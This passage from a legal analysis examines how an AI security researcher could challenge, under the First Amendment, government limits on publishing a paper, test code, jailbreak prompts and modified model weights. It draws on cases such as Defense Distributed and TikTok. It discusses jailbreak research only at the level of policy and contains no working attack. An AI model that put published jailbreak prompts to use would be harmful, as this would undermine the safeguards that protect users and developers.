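Her complaint should quote the letter, describe the agency's power over the conference, and explain why each item is speech. The choice of court matters mainly for the code and weights, because a coercion claim fails if the suppressed material isn't speech. She has no statute to challenge as a whole. She could argue that the agency had no authority to issue the letter, but the government would reply that a recommendation binds nobody, so it is not a final decision a court can review.

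The government has a strong defence. Its officials may know about attacks that conference organisers have never heard of, and they would warn people less often if every warning led to a lawsuit. The organisers had read the public reports on AI hacking and may have wanted a review panel anyway, and nobody lost any funding. The researcher would answer that an organiser who depends on federal money cannot safely test whether the hint was serious, and that the agency may not use hints to get a restriction it could not lawfully order.

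The government's internal emails would probably decide the case, so the challenger would ask for them before seeking an injunction. The government would try to withhold some as confidential deliberations or classified threat reports. If the emails show that officials made a threat, a court should treat the threat as an informal prior restraint and hold the government to the same standard as if it had banned the paper. The challenger should lose if officials only expressed concern.

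Even if the researcher wins, the judge can only order the officials to stop threatening people, and the conference could still reject her paper. She probably could not recover damages either, because the Supreme Court held in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people cannot sue federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation. That rule does not protect state officials such as Vullo.

### The statute: whom to sue, where and when

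Suppose Congress drafts a statute that defines the work it covers, gives the agency 30 days to review the work, and makes the agency go to court if it objects, as *Freedman* requires. Without those safeguards, the statute would probably fail on procedure like the Hold Act, at least for the paper.

She would sue the head of the agency and the Attorney General, and nobody would dispute state action. She has finished files and faces a criminal penalty, so she should have standing under *Driehaus*. The government might argue the case is not ripe because the agency could clear her work within a week. She would reply that the compulsory wait is itself the injury. A colleague who wants to read the files could join as a plaintiff, like the Second Amendment Foundation, whose members wanted to receive Defense Distributed's files. His statement would also help prove that the code has readers. Her university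 job may help too, because Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic AI research but think courts might treat company research as a less protected kind of speech.

A researcher can usually sue a federal agency in the district where she lives. If she lives in Ohio, the First Amendment covers her source code under *Junger*. In Texas, the Fifth Circuit's approach to temporary relief would hurt her. In California, the government would cite *United States v. Mak* (2012), which involved a man who tried to take submarine technology to China. The Ninth Circuit held that the arms-export rules were content-neutral because they defined technical data by its function, not its viewpoint. Congress could also remove her choice of court, as it did in the 2024 law on TikTok, which sent challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC.

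A dispute over which court should hear a case can take years. Defense Distributed sued New Jersey's attorney general in Texas in 2018 and later added the State Department to the case. In April 2021 a Texas judge separated the two claims and sent the one against the attorney general to New Jersey. The plaintiffs appealed the next day but did not ask for the transfer to be paused, and they waited almost two months to seek an emergency order. By then the New Jersey court had merged the claim with another case. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2022 that the transfer was wrong, but the New Jersey court refused to send the claim back, and the Third Circuit upheld that refusal in 2026. The researcher can avoid this by suing only the federal government, in her home district.

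### What the complaint must say

After Krause's ruling, the plaintiff should explain in her complaint why the statute applies to each item and why the item is speech. She can explain briefly why the paper is speech, but if it contains no working method, it may be hard to show that the statute covers it. The statute plainly covers the prompts and weights, but to establish that they are speech, she has to show that other researchers learn something from them.

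To show that the statute covers her prompts, the researcher has to suggest that they work, which a prosecutor would otherwise have to prove. She can limit this risk by claiming only that the statute arguably covers them, since *Driehaus* did not require the plaintiffs to admit breaking the law. She should also give the judge the working prompts under seal to keep them out of the public court record, where the Boston students' slides ended up. If the judge asks for more detail, she should supply it, which Defense Distributed did not do.

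She could also argue that the statute is vague, but Krause rejected a similar argument. New Jersey's law covered files that "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun, and the plaintiffs said that a file useful to one programmer may be useless to another. Krause answered that the law's coverage depended on what the file could do, not on the programmer's skill. The researcher has a slightly better argument about prompts, because whether a jailbreak works depends on the model, and the developer may later change the model. She might then have no way to know whether the law still covers her prompt.

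### Attacking the whole statute

The researcher can ask the court to strike down the whole statute, which is called a facial challenge, or only to stop the government from using it against her. *Moody* makes a facial challenge much harder. Justice Kagan wrote that the Court has made such challenges "hard to win". A court must first work out everything the law covers and decide which applications are unconstitutional. A free-speech plaintiff wins only if those applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones.

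The lower courts had mainly considered how the Florida and Texas laws applied to feeds such as Facebook's. Nobody had established whether the laws covered Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy or payments between friends on Venmo. The Supreme Court therefore set aside both appeals rulings and sent the cases back, but it made clear that Texas would probably lose if it tried to defend applying its law to Facebook's main feed.

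The researcher would have to do similar work for the clearance statute. She would point to student papers, security firms' test tools and hobbyists' reports. The government would point to instructions for making pathogens, attacks on power grids and the weights of very powerful models. If weights aren't speech, every use of the statute against weights counts in the government's favour. Kagan did not settle whether a law's main uses should count for more than its unusual ones, so both sides could argue about which uses are typical.

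The older kind of facial challenge, against laws that give officials unlimited discretion, may not require this comparison, because the same defect affects every application. But Congress drafted this statute to limit the agency's discretion, so that challenge is weak here.

She should therefore concentrate on her own four items and attack the whole statute only as an alternative. But if Congress had exempted, say, research by military contractors, the narrower claim might prevent her from using that exemption against the statute. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), TikTok argued that the law against it was content-based because part of it exempted apps for product and travel reviews. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because the exemption had no effect on TikTok and the company was challenging only the law's use against itself.

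### Publishing while the case continues

A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that protects one side until the court decides the case. To get one, the researcher must show that:

- she will probably win;
- she will otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment cannot repair;
- this harm outweighs the harm an injunction would do to the government;
- an injunction would not damage the public interest.

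In most free-speech cases, a plaintiff who will probably win also meets the other requirements for a preliminary injunction, because courts treat even a short loss of speech rights as irreparable harm and see a public interest in enforcing the Constitution. But Defense Distributed's earlier case, against the State Department, shows that a court can refuse an injunction without considering whether the plaintiff will win.

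In May 2013 the department told the company to take down its files for a plastic pistol called the Liberator and for other gun parts. The department said that the arms-export rules required its approval because foreigners could download the files. The company removed them and asked which ones the rules covered. The department took about two years to answer. According to Lawfare, the department decided that the rules covered six of the original files and several new ones. The company sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction, which the trial judge refused.

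In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld, by two votes to one, the refusal to grant an injunction. Judge Davis (2016), in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, assumed for the sake of argument that the company was suffering irreparable harm. He reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would deprive the company of its rights temporarily, whereas if the court wrongly granted it, the files "would remain online essentially forever" and the damage to national security would be permanent. Davis concluded that the trial judge could reasonably prefer the temporary harm. He expressly took no position on whether the files were speech, which level of scrutiny applied or whether the rules were a prior restraint. He added in a footnote that even a First Amendment violation "does not necessarily trump the government's interest in national ...".

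The company pointed out that websites such as the Pirate Bay already carried its published files. Davis replied that most of the possible harm had not yet happened, because the company also planned to post new files.

Judge Edith Jones dissented. She thought the rule was content-based, since the department had no interest in design files for jewellery or kitchen equipment. She also thought it was far too broad, because it could apply to a hobbyist who discussed gun construction on a blog. The files did not run a printer by themselves, and in her view they differed from blueprints only in degree. She noted that in nearly forty years the department had never before enforced its rules against files posted online, and that courts could not review a refused licence.

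The Fifth Circuit declined to rehear *Defense Distributed v. United States* (2017). *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020), an account by one of the company's lawyers, reports the vote as nine to five. A dissent from that decision objected that the panel had relied on a "mere assertion" of a national-security interest. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the government cannot suffer harm when a court stops it from acting unconstitutionally.

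These critics are right about the main point. Whether publication would do permanent damage depends on what the files enable and what people can already do without them, and much the same evidence shows whether the government may restrict them. Davis's comparison also assumes that the plaintiff's loss is brief, but Defense Distributed could not legally post its files from May 2013 until the summer of 2018. Still, he was right that publication cannot be reversed, and the government would say the same about every item in the example release.

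The argument is strongest for the weights and weakest for the paper. The statute's 30-day deadline would also help the government, because a judge may see little urgency if the researcher will have an answer within weeks.

Another difficulty is who bears the burden of proof. The government had to justify stopping publication in the Pentagon Papers case because it needed a court order to do so, whereas in the Texas case it already had a rule and the publisher needed the order. The researcher would cite *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), a case about a religious group's sacramental tea, in which the Supreme Court said that whoever bears the burden at trial also bears it at this stage. If the government must justify the statute at trial, it should therefore have to show at the first hearing that it probably can. The Fifth Circuit avoided that question by not considering who was likely to win.

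A court outside the Fifth Circuit would probably let the researcher publish the paper, and might let her publish the test code too. It would probably make her wait to publish the weights, and could rule either way on the prompts. Even if she won an injunction, she would face some risk, because the Supreme Court has never settled whether prosecutors can charge someone for what she did under a temporary injunction that a higher court later overturns.

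### The government's strongest case

The government would rely heavily on *TikTok*. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. The government feared that China could use ByteDance to collect personal information about 170 million American users. When the company argued that China was unlikely to do this, the Supreme Court answered that judges owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress", especially on national security, where good evidence can be hard to get. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government did not have to show that China had already taken the data, because it had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence.

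Government lawyers would build on this by arguing that courts are badly placed to second-guess Congress's prediction, made after hearing from intelligence agencies, that published attack methods will help criminals before defenders can respond. They would say the statute does not favour any opinion about AI, since researchers may still report that a model is dangerous and criticise its developer. It delays only working methods, and only for a short time unless a judge agrees to a longer ban. They would also argue that voluntary review is not enough, because one author who refuses can publish what everyone else has withheld. Punishment afterwards is not enough either, because it does not remove the files from other people's computers and cannot reach attackers abroad. Finally, they would say the government is restricting the prompts and weights because what they make a machine do is dangerous.

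The government should support this with evidence about her particular files. Agency scientists could run her prompts and weights against a test network and compare the results with what attackers can already do. Evidence about timing would be the most useful. If developers usually need three weeks to repair a model after a report, and criminals use new jailbreaks within a day, a 30-day delay has an obvious purpose.

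The government might want to show some of this evidence only to the judge. The Ninth Circuit considered classified evidence in *Twitter v. Garland*. The government also filed classified evidence in the TikTok case, but the Supreme Court said it relied only on the public record. The researcher should ask the court to do the same, or at least to give her an unclassified summary and let a lawyer with a security clearance review the evidence. Secrecy would be especially unfair if the evidence concerned her own prompts, because she may be best able to notice if the agency tested them wrongly.

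### The researcher's reply

*TikTok* is weaker support for the statute than the government would suggest. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, because Congress had regulated who could own a company. It stressed that its decision was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis. It chose intermediate scrutiny partly because TikTok could not escape the ban by changing its videos, which showed that the law was not about content. That reasoning helps the researcher, since she can escape the statute by deleting her appendix of prompts. The Court also said that a law can be content-based because it regulates speech by "function or purpose", and gave the ban on material support for terrorists as an example. This weakens the argument from *Mak* that a rule about a text's function is neutral.

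A court should therefore apply strict scrutiny in the paper's case and treat the statute as a prior restraint. Strict scrutiny would not guarantee that the challenge succeeds. The appeals court in the TikTok case assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law, and the government won *Humanitarian Law Project* even though the law restricted speech because of its content. But neither law required private authors to get permission before publishing their work. Justice Harlan did argue that courts should defer to officials in the Pentagon Papers case, but he was writing in dissent.

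She would also argue that the government has less restrictive options. It could pay for faster repairs, prosecute people who knowingly help attackers, or require authors to warn the developer when they publish. If the agency objects to her paper, it should have to meet something like Justice Stewart's test, which a general prediction by Congress cannot satisfy.

Her reply is convincing for the paper and fairly convincing for the test code. It is much less convincing for the weights, which the First Amendment may not cover. If it does, a court would probably follow *Corley* and apply intermediate scrutiny, which the government can pass easily when it cites national security, as *TikTok* shows. The prompts are the closest question. The statute restricts them because of their content, which helps her, but a prompt that works immediately against a model that has no available fix is also the government's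 best example of direct harm.

### What a judge could order

If the researcher wins, the judge could declare the statute unconstitutional as applied to particular items and forbid the agency to enforce it against her. The order would probably not protect other authors, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges likely lack the power to issue injunctions that protect everyone in the country. To cover other authors, she could bring a class action or sue alongside a professional society whose members write similar papers. An appeals court ruling in her favour would also bind the trial courts in that circuit.

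The judge could strike down the clearance rule for papers and leave it in force for weights if the two parts can operate separately. In *Bernstein*, the parts of the encryption regulations could not, so Judge Patel's order covered more than source code. Congress could avoid that result by putting papers and weights in different sections.

### When the government changes the rule

Many of these cases end before any court decides the main question. A case becomes moot when nothing remains for a court to decide, but the government cannot always make it moot by backing down. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had removed a man from the No Fly List and said they would not put him back based on what they currently knew. The Supreme Court unanimously let his lawsuit continue because the government had not shown that it would not do the same thing again. An agency that withdraws its letter to the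 conference, or promises not to prosecute the researcher, should face the same difficulty. Bernstein lost his case after similar assurances, but on standing or ripeness rather than mootness.

Repeal usually ends a request for an injunction. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that such a request against New York City's limits on transporting guns was moot because the city and state had changed their rules. It sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether the plaintiffs could still seek damages. If Congress repealed the clearance statute, the researcher's request for an injunction would almost certainly be moot. If it only shortened the wait from 30 days to 20, she could continue her suit, because the new version would burden her in much the same way.

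The agency could also clear her paper soon after she sues. Her claim about that paper would then be moot, unless the court applied an exception for disputes that end too quickly to be litigated and are likely to happen again to the same person. A researcher who publishes several papers a year should qualify, which is a good reason to describe her future work in the complaint.

A lawsuit can continue after the challenged rule is withdrawn if the plaintiff seeks damages. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), a public college in Georgia stopped a student from handing out religious literature, then dropped its policy. The Supreme Court held that his claim for nominal damages, which can be as little as one dollar, could continue. A damages claim would help the researcher against a state university but probably not against a federal agency.

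The government may also avoid paying a challenger's legal fees by changing the rule before a final judgment. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), drivers won a preliminary injunction against a Virginia law, and the state then repealed the law. The Supreme Court held that the drivers could not recover their fees under the main civil-rights fee statute because they had never won a lasting judgment.

A court can also block a settlement. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2017) urged the Supreme Court not to hear Defense Distributed's case and cited two planned rule changes. The Court declined the case, and in 2018 the State Department agreed to drop the restriction on posting the files. Gun-control groups and about two dozen state attorneys general then went to court to stop the settlement. Blackman recalls arguing four emergency motions in four courts within five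 days. He won three, but the fourth court blocked the settlement. People had already downloaded the files thousands of times. More than thirteen years after the State Department's first letter, neither the Fifth Circuit nor the Third has decided whether the files are speech.

### Likely results

The table gives estimates of the likely final result if no settlement or rule change ends the case first. The estimates for code and weights could change quickly if the Supreme Court takes Defense Distributed's current case.

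| Version of the norm | Item | Likely result for the researcher | Confidence | Fact that would most change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private agreement | Each of the four items | Loses | High | Proof that an official caused the rejection |
| Agency's hint | Paper | Loses on standing | Medium | An email in which the conference says it rejected the paper because of the letter |
| Agency's hint | Test code | Loses on standing | Medium | Proof that the website accepted similar code until the letter arrived |
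| Agency's hint | Jailbreak prompts | Loses on standing | Medium to high | A specific threat about these prompts |
| Agency's hint | Modified weights | Loses | High | A specific threat, together with a ruling that weights are speech |
| Statute | Paper | Wins | High | A complete, usable attack in the text |
| Statute | Test code | Wins | Medium | Proof that the code can carry out attacks by itself |
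| Statute | Jailbreak prompts | Narrowly wins | Low | Proof that they give attackers a serious new ability that the developer could remove within weeks |
| Statute | Modified weights | Loses | Medium | Proof that researchers can read weights for ideas, as they read source code |
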